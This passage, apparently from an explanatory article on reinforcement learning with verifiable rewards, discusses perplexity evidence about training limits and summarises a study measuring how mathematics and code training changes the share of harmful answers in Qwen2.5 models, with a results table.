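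The probabilities of specific texts suggest that training sometimes exceeds the formula's limits. Wu and colleagues measured the probabilities that ProRL and its starting model assign to reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4. On olympiad questions that only ProRL solved, perplexity (the inverse of the geometric average token probability) fell from 1.65 under the starting model to 1.38 under ProRL. This gain of 0.18 nats per token multiplies the probability of a 100-token text by about 58 million.

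For 0-or-1 rewards, the earlier limit of one over the reference's success rate also holds after resets, so such an increase would fit the formula only if the starting model succeeded less than once in 58 million attempts. That is possible but seems unlikely for these questions. A simpler explanation is that training changed the model's general style, which affects every text it might write. The figures cover only a handful of questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

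### Measured changes in safety

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied whether RLVR on mathematics and code makes models less safe. They start from the formula for π*, which implies that the change in the probability of a safe answer equals the covariance between safety and the weight exp(r/β) under the reference, divided by the average weight. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

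When they aren't independent, the change is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between π* and the reference. This bound is often too loose to help. For example, when β is small and the reference solves a prompt half the time, the chi-squared divergence is close to 1, so the bound allows a change of almost 100 percentage points.

The theorem also compares safety and reward on the same prompt, but training on mathematics never scores an answer to a harmful request. We therefore can't predict from the objective how the model will answer one, and have to test it.

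Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. After RLVR, the share of answers that a judge model labeled harmful fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. A second judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 4, changed by an average of −0.02, too little to distinguish from zero. After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, the harmful share rose by 25 percentage points and the score by 0.83.

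These averages hide differences between models. The table gives the share of harmful answers on the largest dataset, with 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
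| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

On this dataset, the harmful share rose for four of the five models and fell only for the mathematics model, which had answered most of the harmful prompts to begin with. Three of the increases are small enough to be noise, but the 32B model's increase from 9.9% to 15.7% probably isn't. RLVR still did much less damage than supervised training from the same 32B model, although the two used different data.

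The KL penalty was probably too weak to explain the difference. In the models that Cho and colleagues trained themselves, β was apparently 0.0001 for the 7B size and 0.001 for the 32B, which sets no meaningful upper limit on the probability of any output. A more likely reason is that the policy learned from its own answers to mathematics problems, which put little pressure on it to change how it responds to harmful requests.

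The tests also couldn't detect changes in very rare behavior. If training raised the probability of some harmful answer from one in a billion to one in 10,000 on every prompt, sampling one answer to each of the 1,418 prompts would miss the harmful answer 87% of the time.
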